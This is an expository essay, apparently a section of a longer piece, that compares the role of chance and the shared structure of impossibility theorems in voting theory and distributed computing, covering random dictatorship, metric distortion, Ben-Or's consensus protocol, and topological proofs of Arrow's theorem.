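Maximal lotteries also fail to select the compromise in the example with 100 voters. Because 51 voters rank a first, a is the Condorcet winner and wins for certain.

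### Measuring the loss

Research on metric distortion measures how far these schemes' results fall short of the best choice. It treats voters and alternatives as points on an unknown map, where voters prefer closer alternatives.

The example with 100 voters can be laid out along a street. Site a is at one end, and measured from there, the 51 voters live at 400 metres, c is at 900 metres, the 49 voters live at 1,400 metres and b is at 1,800 metres. If a voter's utility is 1.4 minus the distance in kilometres to the chosen site, everyone has the utilities given above. Everyone would walk 500 metres to c. Under random dictatorship the average expected walk is 900 metres, or 1.8 times as far.

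The distortion of a rule is the largest value this ratio can take over all elections and all maps that fit the ballots. Random dictatorship with n voters has a distortion of 3 − 2/n, a result that *An improved bound for the randomized metric distortion problem* (2026) credits to Elliot Anshelevich and John Postl.

To prove the upper bound, let o be the best site, and suppose the draw picks voter v, who lives at distance D from o. The winner is no further from v than o is, so it is at most 2D from o. Every other voter walks at most 2D further than they would to o, and v walks no further, so the total distance grows by at most 2(n − 1)D. Averaged over all n possible draws, the increase is at most 2(n − 1)/n times the total distance to o, which gives a ratio of at most 3 − 2/n.

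The bound is tight. Suppose 99 residents live next to the library, and one lives halfway between the library and the pool, 1 kilometre from each. The lone resident ranks the pool first. If the library is chosen, the residents walk 1 kilometre in total. With probability 1/100, the draw picks the lone resident, the pool is chosen, and the total rises to 199 kilometres. The expected total is therefore 2.98 kilometres.

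No deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3, even with two voters. Suppose the voters disagree about two sites 2 kilometres apart, and the rule chooses the first. The voter who prefers it may live halfway between the sites, and the other voter next to the second site. Their distances to the chosen site then total 3 kilometres, compared with only 1 kilometre to the other site. A coin toss would give an average total of 2 kilometres, and no lottery can guarantee a lower average in this case.

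Some deterministic rules do achieve 3. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Plurality Veto. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first, and voters then take points away from their least favourite alternative that still has any. Plurality Veto has no dictator, so voters sometimes gain by lying, and the guarantee holds only for the rankings they submit. Random dictatorship has a slightly better guarantee and gives voters no reason to misreport their rankings. By this measure, it is better than Gibbard's verdict suggests.

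Schemes that are not strategy-proof can do better still:

| Rule | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic rules | 3 |
| Random dictatorship | 3 − 2/n |
| Maximal lotteries | 3 |
| Maximal lotteries mixed with a second rule (2024) | 2.753 |
| Equal mixture of maximal lotteries and a veto rule (2026) | 2.5 |
| Cai and colleagues' rule (2026) | 2.1248 |
| Lower bound for any lottery | 2.1126 |

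The mixtures work because the maps that are worst for maximal lotteries are good for the other rule. Cai and colleagues instead change the game that defines maximal lotteries. In the simplest version, one player draws two alternatives from a lottery, the other names a single challenger, and a random voter picks their favourite of the three. The first player's best lottery has a distortion of 7/3, and a more general version of the game gives the record of 2.1248.

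These lotteries may spread probability over many alternatives, including some that most voters find unacceptable, which makes them hard to explain and audit. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, prove that a lottery over two well-chosen alternatives can always achieve a metric distortion below 3, though their proof guarantees only a minute improvement. No two-alternative lottery can guarantee a distortion below 7/3. If half of the voters share a first choice, a simple formula achieves 7/3.

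Cai and colleagues cite a proof that a rule that always elects some voter's first choice can't guarantee a distortion below 3 in elections of every size. By Sonnenschein's observation, this covers every strategy-proof scheme that is Pareto optimal. The guarantees of 2.753 and below therefore all come from schemes that voters can sometimes manipulate or that sometimes elect an alternative every voter ranks below the same other alternative.

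## Does chance do the same job in both fields?

Chance can break a symmetry, or it can keep an opponent from knowing what comes next. A coin toss decides which football team kicks off because nothing else about the two teams settles the question. The toss would be just as fair if the referee had made it a week earlier and told both captains. A penalty taker may also toss a coin to pick a corner, but that toss is useless if the goalkeeper knows the result. To find out which role chance plays in a procedure, we can fix all the random results in advance, make them public and see what goes wrong.

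### Identical processes

Suppose four processes are arranged in a ring, pass messages clockwise and have to choose one of themselves as leader. They have no names and all run the same deterministic program. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no such program works. If processes on opposite sides of the ring start in the same state and act in step, they receive the same messages and stay in the same state, so when one declares itself leader, the opposite one does too.

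Itai and Rodeh, in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, use coin flips to elect a leader among processes that know the size of their ring. In a ring of four, each process becomes a candidate with probability 1/4, and every candidate sends a one-bit message around the ring so that all four can count the candidates. If there is only one, as happens 42 percent of the time, it becomes the leader. If there are several, only they take part in the next phase, where each becomes a candidate again with probability 1/2 if two are left or 1/3 if three are left. If there are none, the phase starts again. Four processes need 2.24 phases on average, and the average approaches 2.44 as the ring grows.

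Two years before Ben-Or's protocol, Lehmann and Rabin (1981) gave, in *On the Advantages of Free Choice*, what they describe as the first example of a problem that probabilistic processors can solve and deterministic ones provably cannot. In this problem, philosophers sit around a table with one chopstick between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent chopsticks to eat. If all follow the same deterministic program, a scheduler can let them act in turn, one step each. After every round they are again all in the same state, for instance each holding the left chopstick and waiting for the right, so nobody ever eats.

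In Lehmann and Rabin's solution, a hungry philosopher picks a side at random, waits for that chopstick, picks it up, and puts it down if the other one isn't free. With probability 1 somebody eventually eats, even if the scheduler's choices can depend on all past draws. The scheduler can still starve all but one philosopher, so Lehmann and Rabin add a rule that makes philosophers give way to hungry neighbours who have waited longer. Herescu and Palamidessi, in *On the generalized dining philosophers problem*, show that both versions can fail when the seating isn't a simple circle, and propose giving the chopsticks random priorities instead.

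Neither electing a leader in a ring nor the dining philosophers problem would require coin flips if the participants had distinct numbers. The process with the highest number could lead the ring. One philosopher could always reach for the left chopstick first while the others reached for the right, so they would never all get stuck.

Coin flips can distinguish identical processes only if the processes get different flips. Fraigniaud, Gelles and Lotker (2021), in *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing*, study identical processes that may share a source of random bits. They cite a finding that more than 250,000 supposedly independent devices had generated the same "random" login keys. If the processes communicate on a blackboard, where everyone can read every message but not who wrote it, they can elect a leader if and only if there is a source that only one process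 uses. With a private channel between each pair, they can always elect a leader if the numbers of processes using each source have no common divisor above 1. For example, if three processes share one source and two share another, two of the three can pair off with the other two, and all four drop out, leaving the fifth as leader. If exactly two processes share each source, some ways of numbering the channels make an election impossible.

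A common coin therefore does not help elect a leader on a blackboard, but it is ideal for Byzantine agreement, where the processes need to agree on the same value. Fraigniaud and colleagues note that, without faults, even identical processes can reach consensus without coins.

### Tied ballots

The voting counterpart of the ring is an election in which two voters disagree about two alternatives. No deterministic rule can be both anonymous and neutral in this case. Dhar, Mittal and Thomas (2026) point out in *Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* that if a neutral rule elects the first voter's choice here, and extra support never hurts an alternative, then the first voter is a dictator.

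The economist Hervé Moulin worked out which elections have this problem. Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, state his results for n voters and m alternatives:

- An anonymous, neutral and Pareto optimal rule that always picks a single winner exists if and only if no prime number up to m divides n.
- Without Pareto optimality, such a rule exists if and only if m is not a sum of divisors of n greater than 1, where the same divisor may appear more than once.

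The town has five residents and three projects, and neither 2 nor 3 divides 5, so a suitable rule exists. Ozkes and Sanver use repeated plurality, which keeps only the alternatives with the most first places, recounts the ballots among those, and repeats until nothing changes. If k alternatives remain at the end, each has the same number of first places, so k must divide the number of voters. With five voters and three alternatives, k can only be 1. On the town's original ballots, the park and the library survive the first count, and the park then beats the library three to two.

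With six residents no such rule exists. Suppose two of them rank the projects park-library-pool, two library-pool-park and two pool-park-library. If we rename the park "library", the library "pool" and the pool "park", we get the same six ballots, cast by different people. An anonymous rule must then pick the same name as before, but a neutral rule must pick a different one because the winning project has been renamed.

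Two voters and three alternatives meet only the condition for rules that need not be Pareto optimal, because 3 is not a sum of twos. Suppose both voters rank the pool last and disagree about the park and the library. Swapping the names of the park and the library swaps the two ballots, so neither can win, and the rule has to elect the pool. More generally, Campbell and Kelly (2015) prove in *The finer structure of resolute, neutral, and anonymous social choice correspondences* that whenever m exceeds the smallest prime that divides n, every rule of this kind sometimes elects an alternative that everyone ranks near the bottom.

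A weaker standard of equality makes ties less of a problem. Dhar and colleagues require only that all voters have the same influence, measured for instance by the chance that a voter's ballot is decisive when everyone else votes at random. One such rule for six voters and two candidates uses ten groups of three voters, any two of which share a member. No matter how the six vote, at least one group is unanimous, and its candidate wins. By this measure, equal influence is possible for every number of voters except 2, 4 and 8.

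Otherwise, something outside the ballots has to break the tie. Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, proves a general result of this kind that also covers chess tournaments and sports leagues. The outside information can be a coin flip, but alphabetical order or a seeding list also works. Moulin, quoted in *Regret-free truth-telling voting rules* (2022), recommends a tie-break that favours some voter or some alternative if the election has to be deterministic. A coin flip has the advantage of favouring nobody beforehand.

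Ties don't explain the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, however. Repeated plurality treats the town's five residents alike and its three projects alike without a coin, but it isn't strategy-proof. The park wins on the original ballots, and two residents rank the library first, the pool second and the park last. If one of them puts the pool first instead, the park and the pool survive the first count, and the pool wins by three to two.

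### Coins that the scheduler cannot foresee

The FLP theorem doesn't depend on symmetry either. It applies to the bank's three servers even though they have names, and it would still apply if they ran different programs. Ben-Or pointed this out in 1983, when he wrote that earlier problems with only probabilistic solutions "required the processes to be symmetric".

Suppose a list fixes in advance what each server's coin will show in every round of Ben-Or's protocol. The protocol is then deterministic, so by the FLP theorem some inputs and schedule keep it running forever. With three servers, a scheduler that has the list can find this schedule by looking one round ahead.

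Say two servers prefer 1 and the third prefers 0, and at least two of the three coins will show 0 this round. The scheduler can then choose which value has the majority in the next round:

- To keep the majority at 1, it lets one server ratify 1 and shows this message to one other server. The third, whose coin will show 0, receives only blank messages and flips.
- To change the majority to 0, it needs exactly two servers to end up with 0. If two coins will show 0, it makes all three servers flip. If all three coins will, it lets one server ratify 1 and keep it, and makes the other two flip.

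Nobody decides in either case, because a decision takes two ratifications. The scheduler chooses between the two options by looking up the next round's coins. At least two will show the same value, so it gives the majority to the other value. It then faces the same situation in the next round, with 0 and 1 possibly swapped, and can repeat this forever.

For any list, either the inputs 1, 1, 0 or the inputs 0, 0, 1 let the scheduler start this way. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0 and the list is random, the scheduler succeeds with probability 4/5. With probability 1/2, at least two of the first three coins show 0 and the scheduler succeeds immediately. With probability 3/8, exactly one shows 0, and the scheduler can keep the majority at 1 and try again in the next round. With probability 1/8, none shows 0 and the servers agree.

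For each list of coin results, some schedule prevents agreement, but different lists need different schedules. A scheduler that doesn't know the list has to choose which servers will flip before it sees the results, and eventually it makes a choice that allows agreement.

It does help the scheduler to see each flip as soon as it happens. From the inputs 1, 1, 0, it can let server C, which prefers 0, flip first while A is still waiting for votes. If C's coin shows 0, the scheduler lets A ratify 1, and the servers remain divided. If it shows 1, the scheduler makes A and B flip as well, and the servers agree only if both of those coins also show 1. The schedules described so far compare like this:

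| What the scheduler knows about the coins | Chance that a round ends with all three servers in agreement |
|---|---|
| Nothing until the round is over | 1/4 |
| Each flip as soon as it happens | 1/8 |
| All flips in this round and the next | 0, given suitable inputs |

A chance of 1/8 per round is still enough for the processes to agree eventually. Aguilera and Toueg's proof shows that, for any number of processes, an adversary cannot prevent this by using past flips more cleverly.

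Other protocols need a scheduler that sees less. Aspnes distinguishes three types:

- A strong scheduler, the kind that Ben-Or's protocol withstands, sees everything that has happened, including all past flips.
- A content-oblivious scheduler sees which operations the processes carry out but not the values involved.
- An oblivious scheduler sees nothing and only chooses which process acts next, so it might as well write down the whole order in advance.

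A protocol by Chor, Israeli and Li depends on hiding past coin flips from the scheduler. Its processes communicate through a shared memory and race through rounds, each flipping a coin to determine whether it advances to the next. Slower processes adopt the preferences of faster ones, and a process wins once it is far enough ahead of all those with different preferences. A strong scheduler can prevent any process from winning by halting each one that advances until the others have caught up.

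An oblivious scheduler can't see the coin flips, so it can't choose whose turn is next based on who is ahead. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (2026) works through a race between two candidates, Alice and Bob, who each advance one step with probability 1/2 on their turn. If Alice has two turns and Bob has one, Alice leads by two steps with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

The unpredictability can even come from the network. Aspnes describes a version of the race without coins, in which random variation in the timing of the processes' steps is enough to produce a winner.

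Agreement can take fewer steps when more is hidden from the scheduler. According to *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems*, a strong scheduler can force any randomised consensus protocol among n processes to take on the order of n² steps in total, or about n per process. The same notes cite a shared-memory protocol by Yonatan Aumann that needs about log n steps per process when the scheduler can't see the processes' internal states or values that no process has read yet.

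### Fixing the draw in an election

Suppose the town uses random dictatorship but holds the draw on Monday, announces that only resident 3's ballot will count, and votes on Tuesday. The rule is then an ordinary dictatorship, which is still strategy-proof but no longer anonymous.

The same happens with the majority vote on a random pair. If the town announces on Monday that the vote will be between the park and the library, the rule is still strategy-proof, but it isn't neutral, because the pool can't win.

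In both schemes, chance plays the same role as in a tied election. It replaces an arbitrary choice of one voter or one pair with a draw that treats them all alike, and nobody could gain by lying even if they knew the result before voting. Secrecy does have one minor effect on incentives under random dictatorship. While the result is secret, any resident who puts anything but their favourite first does worse in expectation. Once they know it, the four whose ballots don't count can neither gain nor lose by lying.

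This also helps explain why random dictatorship needs only a single draw, however many people vote. In asynchronous consensus, the scheduler can respond to each flip, and the processes then have to flip again. *Nearly-Optimal Consensus Tolerating Adaptive Omissions* (2024) credits Aspnes with the first proof that the number of flips must grow at least in proportion to t²/log² t.

Some strategy-proof schemes do depend on secrecy. Suppose only resident 3's ballot counts, and the town tosses a coin to choose between that ballot's top two choices. Resident 3 prefers the pool to the park and the park to the library. An honest ballot gives the pool and the park probability 1/2 each. No other ballot could raise the pool's probability above 1/2 or the combined probability of the pool and the park above 1, so the scheme passes the stochastic dominance test and is strategy-proof.

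If resident 3 knew that the coin would select the second choice, however, the best ballot would be a dishonest one with the pool in second place. Here chance does affect incentives, and it works as it does against the scheduler, because resident 3 has to vote before knowing how the coin will fall.

To produce the same probabilities by a different draw that it could safely announce beforehand, the town would have to draw from deterministic strategy-proof rules. By the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, each of these rules either has a dictator or can elect at most two of the projects. The scheme gives resident 3's last choice probability 0, so none of the rules in the draw may ever elect it. Only four rules meet this condition. One is resident 3's dictatorship, and the other three each take a different pair of projects and elect whichever of the two resident 3 prefers.

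Resident 3 honestly ranks the park second. The dictatorship elects the pool, and so do the two rules whose pair includes the pool. Only the rule for the park and the library elects the park, so the draw must select that rule with probability 1/2. The same reasoning applies to honest ballots that rank the pool or the library second, so the rules for the other two pairs also need probability 1/2 each. The three probabilities add up to 3/2, so no such draw exists.

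The same calculation shows that a safe draw is possible if the second choice gets no more than 1/3. The Borda lottery, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, is exactly at this limit. If the town draws a resident and then draws "first choice" or "second choice" with these probabilities, it must keep the result secret until the votes are in. If it instead draws a resident and a pair of projects, and elects whichever of the two that resident ranks higher, every project has the same chance of winning, but the town can announce the draw before anyone votes.

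## Do the impossibility theorems share a mathematical core?

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson's impossibility proof and Reny's proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem use the same kind of argument. Each starts with participants' inputs that all agree and changes one participant's input at a time until they all agree on something else. The outcomes at the start and end differ, so at least one of these steps must change the outcome.

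The proofs then diverge because a server may crash, while a ballot always arrives. The outcome can't depend on one server's input alone, since the others must be able to decide if that server crashes. In an election, the outcome can depend on one resident's ballot, and the proof shows that the pivotal voter is a dictator.

We can combine the two settings by asking for a voting rule whose result stays the same if any one ballot is lost. Replacing one ballot with another then can't change the result either, because the two profiles are identical once that ballot is missing. By replacing ballots one at a time, we could turn a unanimous vote for the pool into a unanimous vote for the park without changing the winner. No rule that respects unanimity allows this, even with only two alternatives and honest voters.

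The FLP proof cannot reach a contradiction this quickly, because a consensus protocol's decision can depend on timing as well as on inputs. The proof's first walk shows only that some starting state leaves both decisions possible. The contradiction comes from a second walk, along a series of message deliveries.

Coins also affect the two proofs differently. Random dictatorship removes the pivotal voter. The first walk still works for Ben-Or's protocol, so some starting configurations leave both decisions open. The protocol's coins break a later step, in which the scheduler keeps the decision open forever.

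### Rankings as triangles

Topology, the study of properties that shapes keep when we stretch or bend them, allows a more exact comparison. In 1993 Yuliy Baryshnikov proved Arrow's theorem with advanced algebraic topology, hoping to find the common reason behind the many existing proofs. *A Combinatorial Topology Approach to Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol, 2022) replaces most of the algebraic topology with counting, using a method from distributed computing. An article version appeared in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* (Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol, 2026).

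Their basic tool is the simplicial complex, a shape built from points, edges and triangles that meet only along shared edges or corners. For the bank's three servers, we draw one corner for each combination of server and input: A0, A1, B0, B1, C0 and C1. The start 011 is the triangle with corners A0, B1 and C1. The eight possible starts give eight triangles, which form the surface of an octahedron. The starts 111 and 011 share the edge between B1 and C1, because B and C have the same inputs in both. If A crashes at once, that edge represents all the information B and C can have.

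Consensus allows only two joint outputs, all 0 or all 1. In the same drawing, these are opposite faces of the octahedron, and they share no corner.

Rankings of the town's three projects fit into an octahedron too. Imagine three officials, each responsible for one pair of projects. An official reports + if the town ranks the first project of the pair above the second, and − otherwise. The six rankings correspond to these reports:

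| Town's ranking | Library over park? | Park over pool? | Pool over library? |
|---|---|---|---|
| library, park, pool | + | + | − |
| park, library, pool | − | + | − |
| park, pool, library | − | + | + |
| pool, park, library | − | − | + |
| pool, library, park | + | − | + |
| library, pool, park | + | − | − |

Each row differs from the next in one report, and the last row differs from the first in one report too, so the six triangles form a closed band, like a short cylinder. The two remaining combinations, +++ and −−−, are cycles. With +++, the library is above the park, the park is above the pool, and the pool is above the library. They are the two missing faces of the octahedron, so the cylinder is open at both ends.

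Researchers in distributed computing know this cylinder from weak symmetry breaking, a task in which each process outputs one of two values and they must not all output the same one. This rules out the two triangles where all the outputs match, which are the only triangles that consensus allows.

When two voters submit rankings, each official sees how both voters order one pair, which gives four possibilities: ++, +−, −+ and −−. There are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, so the input complex has 36 triangles. In 24 of them, the three officials see three different sign pairs. These 24 triangles form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The same torus appears in the renaming task in which three processes must choose distinct new names from a set of four. In the other 12 profiles, the voters' rankings are identical or exactly reversed.

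Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives means that each official must report without learning anything about the other pairs. His unanimity condition means that an official who sees ++ reports +, and one who sees −− reports −. Arrow's theorem for two voters then means that the officials can avoid cycles in every profile only if all three always copy the same voter.

### How counting produces a dictator

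Unanimity settles what each official does when the voters agree. That leaves two cases for each of the three officials, +− and −+, so there are 2^6 = 64 possible sets of instructions. Only two of these never produce a cycle. Checking all 64 would confirm this, but Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol explain it with a result called the index lemma.

The index lemma applies to a polygon divided into triangles, with every corner colored 0, 1 or 2. On a counterclockwise trip around each triangle, a step from 0 to 1 counts as +1 and a step from 1 to 0 counts as −1. The total is +1 or −1 for a triangle with all three colors, depending on their order, and 0 for any other triangle. Each edge inside the polygon belongs to two triangles and is counted once in each direction, so its contributions cancel. The lemma therefore states that the sum over all the triangles equals the total for a counterclockwise trip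 around the polygon's boundary.

The lemma also holds for the complex of 36 profiles, where an inner edge may belong to four triangles and the contributions cancel in pairs. To apply it, we number the officials 0, 1 and 2. For each corner, we add 1 to its official's number if the official reports + and subtract 1 if the official reports −. The corner's color is the remainder after dividing the result by 3. Three equal reports produce three different colors, while mixed reports repeat a color. If no profile leads to a cycle, no triangle has three different colors, so the total around the boundary is 0.

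The boundary consists of four loops of three edges each. On each loop, all three officials see the same thing:

| What all three officials see | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| ++ | +1, by unanimity |
| −− | +1, by unanimity |
| +− | must be −1 |
| −+ | must be −1 |

A loop of three edges can contribute at most 1 in either direction, so the last two loops must each contribute −1 to cancel the first two. A loop can do this only if its three corners have different colors, so all three officials must give the same answer to +−, and all three must give the same answer to −+.

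These two answers can't be the same. If both were +, for instance, the officials would report +++ when one voter ranks the projects library-park-pool and the other ranks them in reverse. So if the officials answer +− with +, they must answer −+ with −, which means they always follow voter 1. Otherwise, they always follow voter 2.

Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol also give a more visual version that needs only 12 of the 36 profiles, which form a band of triangles. The voters agree at the corners along one edge of the band, so unanimity fixes the reports there, and these reports go once around the cylinder of possible town rankings. The other edge, where the voters disagree, must also go once around the cylinder unless the band tears. Only two arrangements allow this, and they correspond to the two possible dictators.

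The pivotal voter reappears in this picture. Suppose both voters start with the ranking library-park-pool and switch to park-pool-library, voter 1 first and then voter 2. Both rank the park above the pool throughout, so the town does too. The town must put the park above the library no later than it puts the pool above the library. Otherwise, at some point it would rank the pool above the library and the library above the park, and so the pool above the park.

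The voter pivotal for moving the park above the library thus comes no later in the order than the voter pivotal for moving the pool above the library. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol call such a path "bivalent", the word that Fischer and colleagues use for an undecided configuration. Six of these paths lead around the cylinder and back to the start. They give six "no later than" inequalities, which can all hold only if the same voter is pivotal for every pair. With two voters, this voter is the dictator.

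The geometric argument covers only two voters and three alternatives, and Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol extend the result by separate arguments. For more voters, they let one voter copy another and reason from the smaller electorate, much as Sen's proof does for strategy-proof rules. They have to add voters one at a time because Arrow's theorem is false for an infinite electorate. They know of no distributed computing task whose impossibility extends so easily from two dimensions to higher ones.

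### Separate pieces and holes

Consensus is impossible for a different topological reason. Its output complex consists of two separate triangles, whereas the complex of rankings is connected but has a hole through it.

Suppose three asynchronous servers could always reach consensus within some fixed number of steps. We can draw a triangle for every combination of final states they might reach, with one corner for each server's state. Two triangles share a corner if some server is in the same state in both, and that server must then make the same decision in both. Since a server can't tell whether a silent one is slow or has crashed, shared corners connect all the triangles, from those where every server starts with 1 to those where every server starts with 0. Agreement requires all corners of a triangle to have the same decision, so all the connected triangles must have the same decision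 too. This contradicts validity, which requires the servers to decide 1 if they all start with 1 and 0 if they all start with 0.

This argument doesn't help with Arrow's theorem, because the complex of rankings is connected: repeatedly swapping adjacent alternatives can turn any ranking into any other. But unanimity forces the rule's output to go around the hole in the complex, and only a dictatorship does this without producing a cycle.

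Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol make the same distinction. They name Sperner's lemma as the key to the impossibility of consensus and related agreement tasks, and the index lemma as the key to Arrow's theorem, weak symmetry breaking and renaming. The index lemma generalises Sperner's. In one dimension, Sperner's lemma implies that a row of 0s and 1s that starts and ends with different values must change value somewhere. Both walks at the start of this section rely on that fact, so the theorems share a core, though a very elementary one.

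The link to weak symmetry breaking also has limits. In Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol's translation, the processes are the officials, one for each pair of alternatives, and not the voters. The officials don't communicate or crash, whereas communication is central to a distributed protocol. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol leave the case with communication for future work. So although the complexes match, a theorem about one problem doesn't automatically apply to the other.

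### Which profiles cause the trouble

Arrow's theorem requires a rule to accept every profile. Baryshnikov and others conjectured that topology could also determine which restricted sets of profiles allow a rule without a dictator. They proposed testing whether the complex of permitted profiles is contractible, meaning that it can shrink to a single point without tearing. Single-peaked preferences seemed to fit the conjecture, since their complex is contractible and they allow such rules.

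Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol disprove the conjecture with the example of a polarised electorate. There are two right-wing parties and one left-wing party, and no voter ranks the left-wing party between the other two. Voter 1 decides which right-wing party ranks higher, and voter 2 decides whether the left-wing party goes above or below both of them. The result is always a proper ranking, and the rule satisfies Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Yet the complex of permitted profiles has holes, so it isn't contractible.

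They also find that no other test based on shape alone can work. In the town's terms, take this rule for two voters. Voter 1 decides between the library and the park, and the pool goes above each of the others unless both voters rank that project above the pool. The rule has no dictator and satisfies unanimity and independence. It produces a cycle in only two of the 36 profiles:

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Result |
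|---|---|---|
| library, park, pool | park, pool, library | library over park, park over pool, pool over library |
| park, library, pool | library, pool, park | park over library, library over pool, pool over park |

If these two profiles can't occur, the rule works. Now suppose we allow the first profile and instead exclude one in which voter 1 ranks park-library-pool and voter 2 ranks park-pool-library. Rajsbaum and Raventós-Pujol show that the new complex has the same shape as before, but every rule that meets Arrow's conditions now has a dictator. Excluding this profile doesn't help because both voters rank the park first, so unanimity already prevents a cycle there. Whether a dictator is avoidable therefore depends on which rankings the missing triangles represent.

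The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also has a topological proof, which Baryshnikov and Joseph Root gave in 2024. *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework* (Wood, Mendes and Pulaj, 2024) cites it alongside the older combinatorial proofs.

*The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026) starts from the same cylinder, whose two ends correspond to the two cycles. One cycle puts the library above the park, the park above the pool, and the pool above the library. In a consistent ranking, the first two preferences would put the library above the pool, which reverses the third. The same reasoning applied to the other pairs gives every preference in the opposite cycle, so Livson and colleagues treat the two cycles as the same contradiction and glue the ends of the cylinder together.

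The cycles run in opposite directions, so gluing the ends together requires a twist and produces a Klein bottle, a closed surface on which clockwise and counterclockwise can't be told apart consistently. If cycles are legitimate, as in rock-paper-scissors, there is no reason to glue the ends, and the surface remains a cylinder. Livson and colleagues use a related one-sided surface to restate Arrow's theorem, which they describe as a reformulation and not an independent proof.

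### Rankings and crashes in one task

Wood, Mendes and Pulaj combine the two fields more directly. In their task, each process starts with a ranking of m alternatives, at most t processes crash, and every correct process must output a ranking. If all correct processes rank x above y, all their outputs must too. The task drops independence of irrelevant alternatives and doesn't explicitly forbid a dictator, so it looks easier than Arrow's.

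Let the three bank servers rank the town's projects, with at most one crash. They start with the rankings that make pairwise majority voting go in a circle:

| Server | Ranking |
|---|---|
| A | library, park, pool |
| B | park, pool, library |
| C | pool, library, park |

The network is synchronous, and no server crashes in this run. But A can't rule out that B crashed just after sending its last message. In that case A and C are the only correct servers, and both rank the library above the park, so A's output must do so too. A also can't rule out that C crashed in the same way. In that case A and B are the only correct servers, and both rank the park above the pool. A must therefore output its own ranking, library-park-pool.

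The same reasoning applies to B and C. B shares a preference for park over pool with A and for pool over library with C, and together these give B's own ranking. C shares a preference for library over park with A and for pool over library with B, and these give C's own ranking. The three servers therefore produce three different outputs, even though none has crashed and all messages have arrived on time.

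Wood and colleagues prove the general result. If voters may hold any ranking, consensus is impossible in a synchronous network when n is at most mt, and in an asynchronous one when n is at most (m + 1)t. The processes can't even limit themselves to k different rankings, for any k smaller than both m and n. Here is what this means if one process may crash:

| Alternatives | Synchronous: impossible with up to | Asynchronous: impossible with up to |
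|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 processes | 3 processes |
| 3 | 3 processes | 4 processes |
| 10 | 10 processes | 11 processes |

For three alternatives, the synchronous limit of 3t equals the limit for Byzantine agreement without signatures, but nobody lies in this setting, and the 3 comes from the length of the preference cycle.

A fourth server is enough to solve the synchronous example. After flooding, the surviving servers all hold the same collection of rankings, and they need to respect only the preferences that at least three of those rankings share. These preferences can't form a cycle, because some ranking would then have to contain the whole cycle, which is impossible. If all four rankings are available, at most one would oppose each preference in a cycle of three, so at least one would contain all three preferences. If only three rankings are available, all of them would. The servers can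 therefore use a fixed rule to choose a ranking that fits the shared preferences. The same counting argument works whenever n is greater than mt, so the synchronous limit is exact.

The impossibility depends heavily on unanimity counting only correct processes. Under the weaker validity condition for crash faults, which also counts the inputs of faulty ones, flooding would be enough for three synchronous servers, because adopting any one server's ranking respects every preference that all three share.

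The difference is even clearer in the asynchronous case. Ben-Or's protocol lets three servers agree on 0 or 1 despite one crash, but the table shows that they can't agree on a ranking of two alternatives under the same conditions. Suppose A ranks the library above the park, B ranks the park above the library, and C's messages are late. A must decide without C. For all A knows, B has crashed and C agrees with A, so A must put the library first. By the same reasoning, B must put the park first, so they disagree. Ben-Or's validity condition doesn't restrict the output here, because the inputs aren't all the same.

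It is debatable whether a voting system should meet the stricter condition. A server that crashes after sending its ranking has still cast an honest vote, and there is no obvious reason to ignore that vote. The condition makes more sense for Byzantine processes, whose reported rankings may be false. The impossibility also covers them, since a Byzantine process can follow the protocol exactly.

Letting the servers output similar rankings instead of identical ones doesn't help much. One way to measure the distance between two rankings is to count the pairs they order differently. With three projects, the maximum distance is three, and any two of the servers' forced outputs differ on two pairs, so the servers can't guarantee a distance of one or less. For m alternatives, under the same conditions on n, Wood and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a distance below m²/4, rounded down,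 which is at least half the maximum.

Another measure of distance adds up how many places each alternative moves from one ranking to the other. By that measure, the processes can't guarantee a distance smaller than the maximum. By contrast, asynchronous processes can agree approximately on a number despite crashes.

### No room for a dictator

Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem both leave dictatorship possible, but Wood and colleagues prove that their own unanimity condition rules it out. Suppose server A were a dictator and ranked the library above the park, while B and C ranked the park above the library. B and C can't tell whether A has crashed after its last message. If it has, they are the only correct servers and must put the park first. They must therefore do the same when A is still running, so A isn't a dictator. The argument works for any group of up to t processes,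 whether the network is synchronous or not.

If the task again requires independence of irrelevant alternatives, a contradiction follows for any number of processes and at least three alternatives. Arrow's theorem implies that a deterministic synchronous protocol must have a dictator in runs without crashes, but the argument about A shows that it can't have one.

Wood and colleagues also consider the case where no process crashes and the processes don't all have to output the same ranking. Under unanimity and independence, each process must then copy the ranking of one fixed process, which can be different for each. If up to k different outputs are allowed, the processes therefore copy at most k processes' rankings.

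### Why coins do not help

Wood and colleagues' proof needs only one possible run for each set of inputs, and they point out that one can choose such a run even if the algorithm isn't deterministic. In the example with three servers, for any run without crashes, there is another possible run with the same coin flips and messages in which B crashes right after its last message. A still can't tell the two runs apart, so it must put the library above the park. Each server has to output its own ranking, whatever the coin flips are.

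Coin flips help against the FLP theorem because the bad run is endless, and its probability shrinks toward zero as the servers keep flipping. Here the servers disagree as soon as they finish. A protocol that always respects unanimity among correct servers therefore violates agreement on these inputs with probability 1 whenever no server crashes and all three decide.

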